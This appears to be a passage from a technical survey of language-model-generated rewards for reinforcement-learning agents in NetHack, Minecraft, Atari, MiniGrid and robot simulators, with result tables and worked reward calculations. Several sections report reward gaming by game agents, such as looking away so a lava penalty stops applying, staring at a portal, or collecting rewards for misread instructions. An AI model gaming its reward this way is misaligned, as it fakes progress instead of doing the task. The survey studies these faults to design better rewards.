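The agent trained for 4 billion steps using only the skill rewards, according to the published code of *MaestroMotif*. All five skills share one neural network, which receives the name of the active skill as an extra input. When the researchers gave each skill its own output layer instead, performance collapsed. They suspect that the skills interfered with one another's learning because they ran at different rates. The Discoverer ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper.

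Performance also fell sharply when each skill trained in separate episodes, and most skills then failed to increase their own reward. A Merchant that starts alone on the first level has to learn to explore, survive and find a shop before it can practise selling. When the skills took turns within a game, the agent first learned to explore and use stairs, which then brought it to shops and altars. People and Llama had set the rules for taking turns, but the game determined the order in which the skills developed, since the Merchant could practise only once the other skills could reach a shop.

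Henaff and colleagues later tested separate policies and separate rewards in other NetHack agents. An agent that switched between policies but was rewarded only for score did no better than an ordinary agent. Adding a health reward to the ordinary agent's score reward didn't help either, probably because fighting and exploring reduce health. Using one policy for score and another for health did help. Their agent also learned when to switch policies and how long to run each one, so it didn't need fixed code to make those decisions.

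### One task from instruction to play

After training, a user describes a task, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama writes a new program that combines the skills without changing them. In the Discovery Hunger task, the agent must find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after becoming hungry, and only then reach Delphi.

The prompt also explained that the Mines begin at a second staircase and that the Discoverer could find food there. It told Llama to use two existing routines for moving between the branches and to go straight to Delphi after the meal.

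Llama's program records whether the agent has explored the Mines and whether it has eaten. It then chooses a skill as follows:

1. Until the agent reaches the Mines, it runs the routine for getting there.
2. When the agent arrives, it records this and selects the Discoverer.
3. It keeps the Discoverer active until the agent has eaten.
4. If the agent has eaten but is still in the Mines, it runs the routine for returning to the main dungeon.
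5. In the main dungeon, it selects the Descender down to level 9, the deepest level that can be Delphi.

The printed program records the meal as soon as it selects the Discoverer for the second time, without checking that the agent has eaten. The method therefore adds a step in which Llama writes code to read such values from the game.

The routine for reaching the Mines selects the Descender on the level with two staircases. If the agent arrives on the next level of the main dungeon instead, the routine selects the Ascender and tries again. It can't control which staircase the Descender takes, so the agent may take the wrong one again.

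In a successful game, the agent explored the first few levels, found the entrance to the Mines, and fought monsters and collected items there. After a few hundred turns it became hungry and ate, then climbed back to the main dungeon and went down to Delphi. It completed the task in about 8 percent of games.

### Results on new tasks

The researchers compared MaestroMotif with a version of Llama that chose every action itself, Motif agents trained separately for each task, and agents trained on the task's own reward plus the score. The results for MaestroMotif are averages over nine combinations of three skill trainings and three sets of generated programs:

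| Task | MaestroMotif | Llama as player | Motif, trained for the task | Task reward plus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 0.1% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Reach Delphi | 29% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Golden Exit: move between the first three levels, collect 20 gold, defeat 25 monsters, then try to quit | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
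| Level Up & Sell: reach experience level 4 on the first level, then sell an item and survive 300 more steps | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| Discovery Hunger | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

MaestroMotif also averaged 0.66 transactions with shopkeepers and learned the blessed or cursed status of 1.6 items on average. Motif agents trained for those tasks averaged 0.08 and 0.05. Another baseline, which was rewarded for similarity between the game's text and the task description, reached the Mines in 3 percent of games and failed at nearly everything else.

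The agent had not trained on any of these tasks in full, but the same people chose both the skills and the tasks, and the skills closely match the tasks. For example, the Merchant's training covers selling, and the training strategy included moving up and down the early levels. The results therefore show that a program can combine familiar behaviours in a new order, but not that the agent can learn new behaviours on demand.

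Extra information doesn't explain why MaestroMotif outperformed the baselines. The researchers gave all of its descriptions to Motif and to Llama as a player, and also gave Llama the generated code. Motif then had a 9 percent success rate at reaching the Mines, and Llama 0.3 percent. Llama still had to choose every action, which seems to have been its main difficulty. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 reached the Mines in 47 percent of games when it could choose from 78 hand-programmed skills, compared with 3 percent when it could choose only single actions.

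Performance also rose clearly with the size of the language model writing the programs, and the test-and-revise step helped only the largest model. Size probably matters more for writing programs than for judging messages, because a single mistake in a program can send the agent to the wrong branch in every game.

### What people, Llama and the game each supplied

| Part | People | Llama | Training in the game |
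|---|---|---|---|
| Skill rewards | Descriptions, and the choice of what captions include | Preferences between captions | Recordings from earlier agents |
| Starting and stopping | Priority for shops and altars | Code that recognises them | Nothing |
| The skills themselves | The set of available actions | Nothing beyond the rewards and code | How to explore, fight, find stairs and sell |
| A new task | The instruction and hints about the dungeon | The program that selects skills | Nothing new |

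People contributed more than the short descriptions suggest. They decided which behaviours were worth learning and in what pattern to practise them, and human players supplied some of the recordings. People also described much of the plan for Discovery Hunger, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well Llama could have planned alone. Llama's main contribution was to turn these contributions into rewards and working code, which would have taken an expert much longer.

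Like Motif's reward, the skills depend indirectly on the game's score. According to the *MaestroMotif* paper, a Motif agent produced the recordings, but according to the code's documentation, they came from agents trained on the score.

### Tasks that stayed out of reach

Minetown and the two tasks with success rates below 8 percent remained mostly unsolved. Much of the difficulty comes from combining unreliable steps. An agent that reaches the Mines in 46 percent of games and Delphi in 29 percent would reach both in about 13 percent if the two were independent. Discovery Hunger also requires a meal and a return journey, so a success rate of 8 percent is not surprising even if the program is correct. Better planning alone wouldn't help an agent much if it often dies before reaching the next step.

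Some behaviour is impossible because no skill provides it. MaestroMotif's agent eats or drinks a random item from its inventory, so no program can make it drink a particular potion. The ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* describes this as a wider problem, since many agents can't see NetHack's menus or their own inventory, and choosing an item means matching a letter in a message to an object.

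Any fixed set of skills also leaves gaps. In one of GPT-5's games, a guard in a vault demanded that the character drop its gold, and none of the 78 skills could do this. After several failed attempts, GPT-5 dropped the gold using single actions and then went back to exploring with a skill. When Cupiał and colleagues removed a group of skills, agents that could also use single actions generally lost less performance. MaestroMotif's programs can only choose among the five skills.

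Llama also received no feedback on whether its rules worked in the real game. The researchers suggest giving it records of play so that it can revise its programs, but they did not test this. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did so in Craftax and its simpler version, Craftax-Classic. Its language model reads the game's manual and proposes skills with their requirements. After the agent's first successes, the model compares these requirements with what happened and corrects them.

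The language model first estimated that the agent would need 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron before mining a diamond. In the agent's games, 9, 5 and 1 were enough. With such corrections, the agent collected a diamond in 88 percent of games, compared with 67 percent without them, and ate a ripe plant in 91 percent, compared with 0. The plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the manual doesn't explain that the agent has to keep eating, drinking and sleeping in the meantime.

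Zabounidis and colleagues then changed a recipe so that an iron pickaxe needed two pieces of iron instead of one. The agent's success at collecting diamonds fell to 5 percent with the old requirements and recovered to 86 percent after the language model used the agent's games to correct them. The model needed no hints from people about the new rule, unlike Llama in the altered Wordle.

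## Minecraft: rewards written as program code

Zabounidis and colleagues used the agent's games to correct a list of requirements. If the reward is a program, a language model can similarly correct the reward itself by reading the code and rewriting the faulty line. *Auto MC-Reward*, which Hao Li, Xue Yang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024, does this for Minecraft. Its language model, GPT-4, never plays but reads records of the agent's failures, so this is another borderline case of learning "without interaction".

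### Three jobs for GPT-4

One round of the method goes as follows:

1. As the Reward Designer, GPT-4 receives a description of the task, some facts about the game and a list of variables. It writes a reward function in Python.
2. As the Reward Critic, GPT-4 checks the program for errors. If it finds one, the Designer rewrites the program, and the check can run up to three times.
3. An agent trains on the reward with PPO.
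4. As the Trajectory Analyzer, GPT-4 receives the success rate and the last 32 steps of ten failed games, and suggests what went wrong. The Designer then revises the program, and a new agent trains on it from the same starting point.

The program can read the distance and direction to the nearest visible block of each type at the current and previous steps. It can also read the agent's health, past positions and inventory changes, and it can store values for later steps. The prompt contains nothing about strategy, such as how to explore or what to do about lava.

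GPT-4 also doesn't choose how large the rewards are. It writes one function for the final outcome and another for progress along the way, and only their signs count:

reward = sign(outcome) × 1 + sign(progress) × 0.1

The agent could already move and dig before it was trained with rewards, because Li and colleagues had trained it to imitate about 153 hours of play by GITM, an earlier system that uses a language model for planning. The training with rewards lasted only 256,000 frames and included a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour.

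### A reward for finding diamonds

In the main task, the agent starts underground with an iron pickaxe, at the depth where diamonds are most common, and has to come within two metres of one. This is a simplified version of GPT-4's program after one revision:

```
progress = 0
if a diamond is visible now and was visible one step ago:
    if it is nearer now:    add 1 to progress
    if it is farther now:   subtract 1 from progress
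if lava is visible:         subtract 1 from progress   (new)
if health has dropped:      subtract 1 from progress

outcome = 0
if a diamond is in reach:   add 1 to outcome
if the agent is dead:       subtract 1 from outcome
```

The first draft lacked the line about lava. It also would have crashed at once, because it compared the agent's health with a stored value that didn't exist yet. The Critic found that mistake. After training, the Analyzer read that an agent had died in lava and suggested teaching it to detect dangerous blocks, so the Designer added the line.

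The draft already penalised death and lost health, but those penalties come once the agent is burning, and it then has to work out which earlier steps led there. With the new line, the agent gets a warning while it can still turn away.

The Critic missed two other mistakes in the printed example and approved the program both before and after the lava revision. The program required a diamond within one metre instead of two, and it swapped the two weights, so that a step towards a diamond earned 1 and reaching it only 0.1. Li and colleagues had told the Critic not to check the program against the task description, which may explain why it missed the wrong distance, but not the swapped weights, because the correct formula was in its prompt. Their finished program for this task has the right distance and weights.

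In another example from *Auto MC-Reward*, the program needed three revisions. The first draft rewarded movement, so the agent moved back and forth, and GPT-4 changed the reward to favour unvisited places. GPT-4 then added a penalty for seeing lava, but the agent looked up or down until the lava was out of view, which also stopped it from exploring. The last revision penalised looking up or more than 45 degrees down, and the agent learned to turn left or right instead.

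GPT-4 could have avoided some of these mistakes more easily than others. Any Minecraft guide warns about lava, so GPT-4 could have included the penalty in its first draft. Looking away is harder to foresee because it depends on the variable listing only visible blocks, which means the program can't distinguish unseen lava from no lava.

The finished program has a similar gap for diamonds, since the agent loses nothing by moving away from a diamond it can't see. Suppose a diamond is 11 steps away and the discount factor is 0.99, as in training. Walking up to it is worth about 1.95. Approaching for 10 steps, turning round, walking back and turning again takes 44 steps, and repeating this loop forever is worth about 2.7. A potential-based reward would remove the incentive, because its penalty for moving away wouldn't depend on where the agent is looking. Li and colleagues don't report any agent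 doing this, perhaps because the penalty for straying from the imitated behaviour made the loop hard to discover.

### Results in Minecraft

Li and colleagues compared their reward with several others, using the same learning algorithm and initial training. The agent had up to 60,000 steps to find a diamond and 2,000 to approach a tree or a cow on an open plain. These are the success rates:

| Training after imitation | Diamond | Tree | Cow |
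|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Reward for success only | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| Novelty bonus | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| Reward for repeating its own past successes | 39.7% | 42.5% | 23.5% |
| MineCLIP, which compares the screen with a written goal | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4's revised program | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

The program did best on all three tasks. It helped most with trees and cows, where the imitating agent was weak, and raised the success rate for diamonds by only about 6 points. The rates have no margins of error, so small differences between rows are uncertain. In the diamond task, the agent escaped from lava 70 percent of the time, up from 47 percent before this training.

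Rewarding only success ruined an agent that had been fairly good at finding diamonds. The agent often ended up staring upwards, unable to break the blocks around it. The success-only reward is therefore a poor baseline for the diamond task, since almost any other reward would look good by comparison.

The researchers also used their method to improve four stages of the full diamond task, in which the agent starts with nothing. In forests, the success rate rose from 28.8 to 36.5 percent. On plains, the imitating agent had never succeeded because it could not collect wood there, and the rate rose from 0 to 28.1 percent. GITM, whose play the agent had imitated, succeeded 55 percent of the time, but it could read the positions of the surrounding blocks while playing, whereas the trained agent used only the picture and its own position.

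### How good the first draft is

Li and colleagues also removed the Critic and the Analyzer to see what each contributed to the diamond task:

| Reward program | Success | Escapes from lava |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.9% | 46.8% |
| First draft | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| Draft checked by the Critic | 40.5% | 40.7% |
| Revised with the Analyzer, without the Critic | 43.1% | 64.8% |
| Full method | 45.2% | 70.0% |

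Training on the unchecked first draft apparently made the agent slightly worse at finding diamonds and clearly worse at escaping from lava. The Critic's check, which needs no results from the game, restored the agent's success at finding diamonds but did not fully restore its ability to escape lava. Most of the improvement in avoiding lava came after GPT-4 had read about the agent's failures.

The Critic still helped once the Analyzer was in use. Li and colleagues explain that, without a check, the Designer might write the lava penalty for a block called "magma", a name that never appears in the game's variable. The program would run without an error, but the penalty would never apply.

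In simpler games, reward code can be good enough without revision. *OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) had a language model write rewards for four Atari games and used them unrevised. The model first wrote small functions describing how objects relate to each other, such as whether two objects collide. In Seaquest and in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, agents trained on these rewards did about as well as agents trained on the real score. In Pong they made clear progress but did worse than the agents trained on the score.

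When Kaufmann and colleagues skipped the step about relations, the Freeway program failed to identify the player's chicken, and the agent learned nothing. The successful program assumed that the player controls the leftmost chicken. This assumption was either a lucky guess or based on prior knowledge, and the language model had no way to check it before the agent was trained.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares first drafts of reward programs with revisions in MiniGrid, the set of small rooms that Six and colleagues also used. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward program, an agent tried it for 500 episodes, and the model could then revise it up to three times. In a corridor task with a key, the success rate was 31.2 percent with first drafts and 86.7 percent after revision. In a small room with a key and a door, agents succeeded 99.8 percent of the time with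 the game's own reward, but only 85.3 percent with a first draft added. In a room with lava, first drafts lowered success from 64.4 to 38.2 percent, and revision raised it only to 54.4 percent. A first draft was therefore of little use in rooms where the game's own reward was already enough, and it could lower the success rate.

Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the drafts. Some gave so much reward for intermediate steps that the agent could score well without finishing the task. Others used the variables or actions incorrectly. A rule detects the first fault when the trial run has an average reward above 0.5 but a success rate below 20 percent. The language model then receives a warning, along with its old program and the results.

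The drafted programs also varied widely in quality. In a larger room with a key and a door, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between programs, compared with 0.3 between training runs on the same program. The standard deviation of values between 0 and 100 is at most about 50, so most programs must have worked almost every time or almost never.

If half of all drafts work, for example, at least one of four independent drafts will work 94 percent of the time. Part of revision's success may therefore come from the extra attempts. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues also found that a population of candidate programs was competitive with revision when given the same four queries to the language model and the same number of episodes. But finding out which draft works still takes trial runs in the game.

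Unlike the basic prompt for first drafts, the revision prompt also listed typical mistakes. When Wang and colleagues put this advice and a full description of the variables into both prompts, the advantage of revision depended on the task and the model. None of the six comparisons (three models on two tasks) remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Some of the improvement that looks like learning from results may therefore come from general advice that people could have given at the start.

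In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a method for simulated robots, a language model reads the environment's code and writes a batch of reward programs. The system trains an agent on each program, and the model uses the best one's results to write the next batch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a program from the first try may not run or may work quite badly.

Even after several rounds, the outcome is unreliable. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka and their own method, LEARN-Opt, ten times on each of five robot tasks. Both methods had five rounds with eight programs each, written by the small model GPT-4.1 nano. In a task where a four-legged robot has to run as fast as possible, these were the average speeds with new random seeds:

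| Reward | Average of ten runs | Best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 5.55 | 7.82 |
| LEARN-Opt | 5.30 | 8.07 |

The simulator's original reward led to a speed of 7.04. On all five tasks, both methods did worse on average than the original reward, although the best run often did better. A researcher who does only one run should therefore expect a worse reward than the original.

Newer methods are meant to make each revision more precise. *CRAFT* (2025), which trains several robots to work together, has the language model split the reward into named parts, such as lifting a pot and keeping it level. Each part's learning curve then guides the revision. *MLREF* (2026) divides the program into modules that the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite separately, so a correction to one module is less likely to damage another that already works.

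### What the program has to read

A reward program also needs something to calculate with. In MetaWorld, GPT-4o's programs needed background knowledge of the environment's functions to make good use of the robot's measurements. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues also tried programs based on images, and compared both kinds with preferences from the much smaller PaliGemma:

| Source of the reward | Extra help | Success |
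|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's code, from measurements | None | 5% (± 3) |
| GPT-4o's code, from measurements | Background knowledge | 76% (± 6) |
| GPT-4o's code, from images | None | 0% (± 1) |
| GPT-4o's code, from images | An expert demonstration | 79% (± 7) |
| PaliGemma's preferences, from images | None listed | 72% (± 8) |

The three high results are too close to rank. With images too, GPT-4o needed outside help to write a good reward program, while PaliGemma did about as well without a demonstration or any measurements.

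However, the 72 percent figure may come from the version of PaliGemma that the researchers had fine-tuned on GPT-4o's captions. Without fine-tuning, PaliGemma led to only 15 percent success on the sweeping task. If the 72 percent is an average over all three MetaWorld tasks, success on the other two would have to be perfect for the model without fine-tuning to reach it.

Every method in this section depends on someone making the environment readable:

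| Method | Access it assumes |
|---|---|
| *Auto MC-Reward* | Distances and directions of visible blocks, inventory, health and positions, plus records of failed games |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | A list of all objects with their positions, sizes and colours |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent's position, what it carries and short texts about events, plus the success rate in trial runs |
| *Eureka* | The environment's source code and a measure of success that people define |
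| *MLREF* | The environment's code |
| *CRAFT* | A description of the environment, an example reward and helper functions, such as one for the tilt of a pot |
| Cardenoso and Caarls | A written description that names each measurement and action, plus data from trained agents |
| Zabounidis and colleagues | The game's own definitions of its blocks and inventory |

LEARN-Opt comes closest to working without such access, since its language model is given no source code and writes its own measures of success. But Cardenoso and Caarls wrote its descriptions partly by reading the simulator's source code. When they replaced LEARN-Opt's measures of success with ones written by people, its average results improved on four of the five tasks.

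More variables don't always help. When Wang and colleagues removed the texts about events, the results stayed the same in one room and improved in another. But a missing variable can make a task impossible to describe. To train an agent to attack cows, Li and colleagues had to add variables for the damage it caused and the number of animals it killed, because the original set included neither.

They also tried to reduce this dependence by using GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, to describe the end of a failed game from video. The Analyzer could then work from that description instead of the game's internal records. The reward program would still need the variables at every step of training, though the trained agent can play without them.

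## Rewards from matching images to text, and the damage done by false positives

A reward program needs variables such as distances and inventories, but a model that compares images with text needs only the screen. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one neural network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

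To use such a model as a reward, a researcher writes the goal as a sentence, such as "milk a cow", which the text network converts to a vector once. The image network converts the screen to a vector at every step, and the agent's reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. ELLM used the same measure to compare two texts, but its captions were accurate because they came from the game's internal state, whereas here the image network also has to recognise what is happening on the screen.

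CLIP's training only requires an image to fit its own caption better than it fits the others. A picture of a cow fits "milk a cow" better than it fits most other captions, even if the agent hasn't milked anything.

### MineCLIP in Minecraft

Fan and colleagues, who built MineDojo, trained MineCLIP, a Minecraft version of CLIP, on 640,000 pairs of short YouTube clips and the players' narration. It takes the last 16 frames as input instead of a single picture, so it can in principle recognise actions as well as objects.

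They compared each clip with several goals at once, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". If P is the probability that MineCLIP gives to the right goal among N goals, the reward is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

With four goals, a clip with P = 0.7 gets a reward of 0.45, and a clip on which MineCLIP does no better than guessing gets zero. Agents trained on this reward milked a cow in 64.5 percent of attempts, compared with 8.6 percent for agents trained on P itself.

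The formula worked less well for objects that don't move. Agents looking for a Nether portal, a gateway to another world, learned to stare at the portal instead of walking up to it. For such tasks, Fan and colleagues rewarded the change in P from one step to the next, so staring earned nothing. This is close to a potential-based reward with P as the potential. But it worked badly for tasks with animals. Success at milking a cow fell to 7.6 percent, perhaps because the agent loses reward when the cow wanders out of view.

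These are the success rates on four of their eight tasks with a success check. The MineCLIP agents also received a bonus for success:

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward | Success bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |

The original CLIP, which was not trained on Minecraft videos, led to no successes on any of the eight tasks. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because Minecraft's animals look too different from real ones.

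For four other tasks, such as digging a hole, the game has no success check, so MineCLIP supplied both the reward and the success labels. Its labels matched human labels almost perfectly on 200 selected episodes per task. However, an agent trained to raise MineCLIP's score may find situations in which MineCLIP's labels and human labels would differ.

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the target was on screen, whatever the agent was doing. They trained a new model to give higher scores when the target looked larger, since a larger target is usually closer. Agents learned better with this model, but an agent asked to milk a cow could still get a high reward for standing close to the cow without milking it.

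### Similar words, different results

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when such rewards are wrong. They distinguish false positives, where the agent earns a reward without following the instruction, from false negatives, where the agent follows it but earns nothing.

The agents follow a walkthrough, a list of instructions written by an expert. In the usual version of this method, the agent earns similarity rewards for the current instruction until they add up to 2, then moves to the next one. False positives can therefore also move the agent to the next instruction before it has carried out the current one.

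Huang and colleagues attribute many false positives to two faults of cosine similarity. The first, which they call state entanglement, is that texts with similar wording get high similarity scores even when they describe different resulting states. Their walkthrough for *Montezuma's Revenge* includes "climb down the right ladder" and "climb up the left ladder", which share most of their words but lead to different places. Negation is an extreme case, because adding "do not" to an instruction changes little of the text but reverses its meaning.

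The other fault is composition insensitivity, which means that the measure can reward an agent for doing parts of an instruction even if it skips other parts or does them in the wrong order. For example, if an instruction in MiniGrid is to touch a red ball and then a blue box, an agent might be rewarded for touching only the ball, or for touching the box first.

To test for these faults, they spoiled correct pairs of behaviour and instruction by playing the frames backwards, negating the instruction, leaving out half of a two-part task or swapping the order of its parts. The model still gave high scores to the spoiled pairs, although its training had included similar pairs as examples of mismatches.

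### Worse than no added reward

Huang and colleagues then trained agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*, Crafter and a MiniGrid task that involves touching a sequence of objects. They used two reward models, both based on CLIP and fine-tuned on expert play. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the current frame, while ELLM− compares it with a recent stretch of play. ELLM− takes its goals from the walkthrough, whereas the original ELLM took them from a language model.

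The models gave false positives in large parts of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewarding agents even for falling off cliffs. In Crafter and MiniGrid, they often gave rewards before the agent had reached the goal. Huang and colleagues don't report an overall rate of false positives. In MiniGrid the models also missed many successes, probably because its plain shapes look unlike CLIP's training images.

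On test data from Crafter, only about 2 percent of the rewards were false positives. But this data came from expert play, and a learning agent gets into many situations that an expert avoids.

The next table compares the agents with DEIR, a novelty bonus that uses no instructions. The score combines the success rates of the separate subtasks, as in Crafter's standard score:

| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | MiniGrid | Crafter |
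|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM− and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In MiniGrid and Crafter, agents did worse with the similarity rewards than with no added reward. In MiniGrid, combining ELLM− with DEIR also reduced DEIR's performance by almost half. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the walkthrough partly explains the Crafter results. It was a fixed list of steps towards a diamond, with no instructions for handling a zombie attack.

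One experiment tested the two kinds of error separately by replacing CLIP with a program that knew the agent's true position. One version left out some of the correct rewards. The other gave all of them but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at wrong places covering a certain share of the map. Adding wrong rewards did more harm than leaving out correct ones. However, the comparison isn't quite even, because 20 percent of a map, for example, contains many more places than 20 percent of a short list of subgoals.

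Another experiment gives clearer evidence. In three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to leave through a particular door. Some agents also received Random Network Distillation's novelty bonus. The last column summarises the reward collected over the whole of training, so it is higher for agents that learn sooner:

| Added reward | Reached the exit | Reward over training |
|---|---|---|
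| None | 0% | all runs failed |
| Correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty and correct rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty, with small rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty, with instructions rewarded in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The agent with only the novelty bonus is equivalent to one whose instruction rewards are all false negatives. It did almost as well as the agent with correct rewards and far better than the two with false positives. When the agent could earn instruction rewards in any order, it kept returning to the door, the last item on the list, without the key that opens it.

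But the first two rows show that false negatives can also be serious. Without a novelty bonus, the agent needed the instruction rewards to succeed at all. Missing those rewards does little harm only if the agent has another reason to explore.

### Why a wrong reward does more harm than a missed one

Suppose an agent starts beside a ladder, and a key 40 steps away gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99. The agent can fetch the key or stay at the ladder, which should earn nothing:

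| Error in the reward | Fetch the key | Stay at the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0 |
| Misses half of all pick-ups | 0.33 | 0 |
| Misses nine out of ten pick-ups | 0.07 | 0 |
| Wrongly pays 0.01 per step at the ladder | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Fetching the key is still the best plan even if the reward misses nine out of ten pick-ups. But a false positive worth 0.01 in reward at the ladder makes staying there better, because the agent can collect it at every step.

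If the agent could get the wrong reward only once, going for the key would again be the best plan, but the agent might still not find it. Suppose an untrained agent reaches the key by accident in one episode out of 1,000 and gets the wrong reward in every second episode. It soon learns to go to the wrong place, and if that place is far from the key, its chance of finding the key might fall to one in 100,000. If the reward instead missed half of the pick-ups, the average wait for the first reward would only double, from 1,000 episodes to 2,000.

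Huang and colleagues also explain the difference with the theory of Cheng and colleagues, in which a heuristic h guesses the value of each state and λ sets how little the agent relies on it. The bias, or the loss from solving the altered task instead of the original one, has an upper bound:

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ × (U + O)

U adds up, with discounting, how far h falls below the true value along the best policy's path. O adds up how far h exceeds the best value achievable in the altered task along the agent's own path. Only O depends on where the agent goes, so it can grow during training, as a stale heuristic's error does.

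O can't be positive if h is pessimistic, which means that in every state

max over actions of (r + γ × the average of h(s′)) ≥ h(s)

A single overrated state can break this condition. A heuristic that is 0 everywhere satisfies it when no rewards are negative, yet gives the agent no guidance. The theory therefore supports caution about false positives, but it doesn't show that an agent will learn quickly from a reward that misses most successes.

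### Paying once, and less for what happens often

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. For an instruction l and a stretch of play τ, the reward is

r(τ, l) = max(b − p(l), 0)

where b is 1 if the similarity reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. They set the threshold using correct examples, with the aim of recognising at least 90 percent of them. The agent earns this reward only once, and then the next instruction begins.

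The term p(l) is the share of steps in the previous round of play at which instruction l passed the threshold. If "climb the ladder" passed on 60 percent of steps, its reward is 0.4, while an instruction that passed on 2 percent gets 0.98. The term comes from mutual information, which measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which instruction it has fulfilled. An instruction that seems fulfilled most of the time reveals little. The exact measure averages log p(l | τ) − log p(l), but Huang and colleagues use a simpler difference without logarithms because it makes training more stable.

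These are the scores with Pixl2R:

| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With the one-time binary reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| With full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| With full BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| DEIR alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Averaged over the three games, BiMI improved Pixl2R by 67 percent and ELLM− by 22 percent. Most of the gain came from MiniGrid. In Crafter, subtracting p(l) hurt performance because the agent has to drink and eat repeatedly to survive, and the formula reduces the reward for frequent successes as likely false positives.

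Compared with using DEIR alone, adding BiMI raised the score by about half in *Montezuma's Revenge*, made little difference in MiniGrid and lowered it considerably in Crafter. Reducing false positives made the instructions much less harmful, but adding the instructions to a novelty bonus clearly helped in only one of the three games.

### Repairing the reward with the agent's own results

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, found similar errors in MetaWorld, the simulated robot arm. They call these rewards fuzzy because the rewards capture roughly what a task is about but get details wrong. An agent trained to close a window moved its gripper near the window but never touched the handle. Another, trained to open a door, moved its gripper to where it should be after the door has opened, also without touching the handle.

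Their method corrects the similarity using the task's own reward. They leave the image-text model unchanged and add a small trainable network after each of its two parts. When the agent has both successes and failures, training compares an image o₊ from a successful attempt with an image o₋ from a failed one, using the loss

max(0, r(o₋) − r(o₊) + δ)

where δ is a margin. If the failed image scores 0.30, the successful one 0.25 and δ is 0.1, the loss is 0.15, and training lowers the first score relative to the second. The same loss also teaches the networks to rank later images from a successful attempt above earlier ones.

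This requires a first success, which a misled agent may never achieve. Fu and colleagues therefore let a second agent, trained only on the task's reward, take turns controlling the arm within each episode. Until the first success, they also rank images by how closely they resemble a picture of the goal. These are the average success rates over ten tasks:

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0% |
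| Task reward only | 37% |
| Task reward and similarity | 28% |
| Task reward and similarity, with the second agent | 54% |
| Full method | 76% |

Using uncorrected similarity again gave worse results than leaving it out, at least with LIV, the image-text model used in these tests. With CLIP, the average was 38 percent, about the same as without similarity. Even the full method never managed to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, or to insert a peg.

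This method trains the model to recognize success, while BiMI only makes the reward more conservative. But the training requires the agent's attempts and a reliable signal of success, so the model now depends on interaction with the game.

### Newer models as judges of images

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about images, and some judge progress better than CLIP. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, gave several models 100 pairs of images for each of four Minecraft tasks and asked which image was closer to the goal. Guessing would score 50 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 76 to 82 percent, CLIP 50 to 64 percent and MineCLIP 39 to 56 percent. Gemma 3, though also newer than CLIP, scored only 50 to 54 percent.

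Chen and colleagues trained one network on Gemini's answers to give each image a value, much as Motif does for messages. A second network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and gives a reward of 1 for progress, −1 for a setback and 0 if the result is uncertain. The result counts as certain only if the network gives the same answer when the two images are swapped. This check filters out some false positives, and performance fell without it.

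| Task | MineCLIP | CLIP | Value network only | Both networks | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 31% | 37% | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Hunt a cow | 9% | 2% | 29% | 52% | 58% |
| Shear a sheep | 20% | 40% | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Fight a spider | 11% | 59% | 53% | 85% | 99% |

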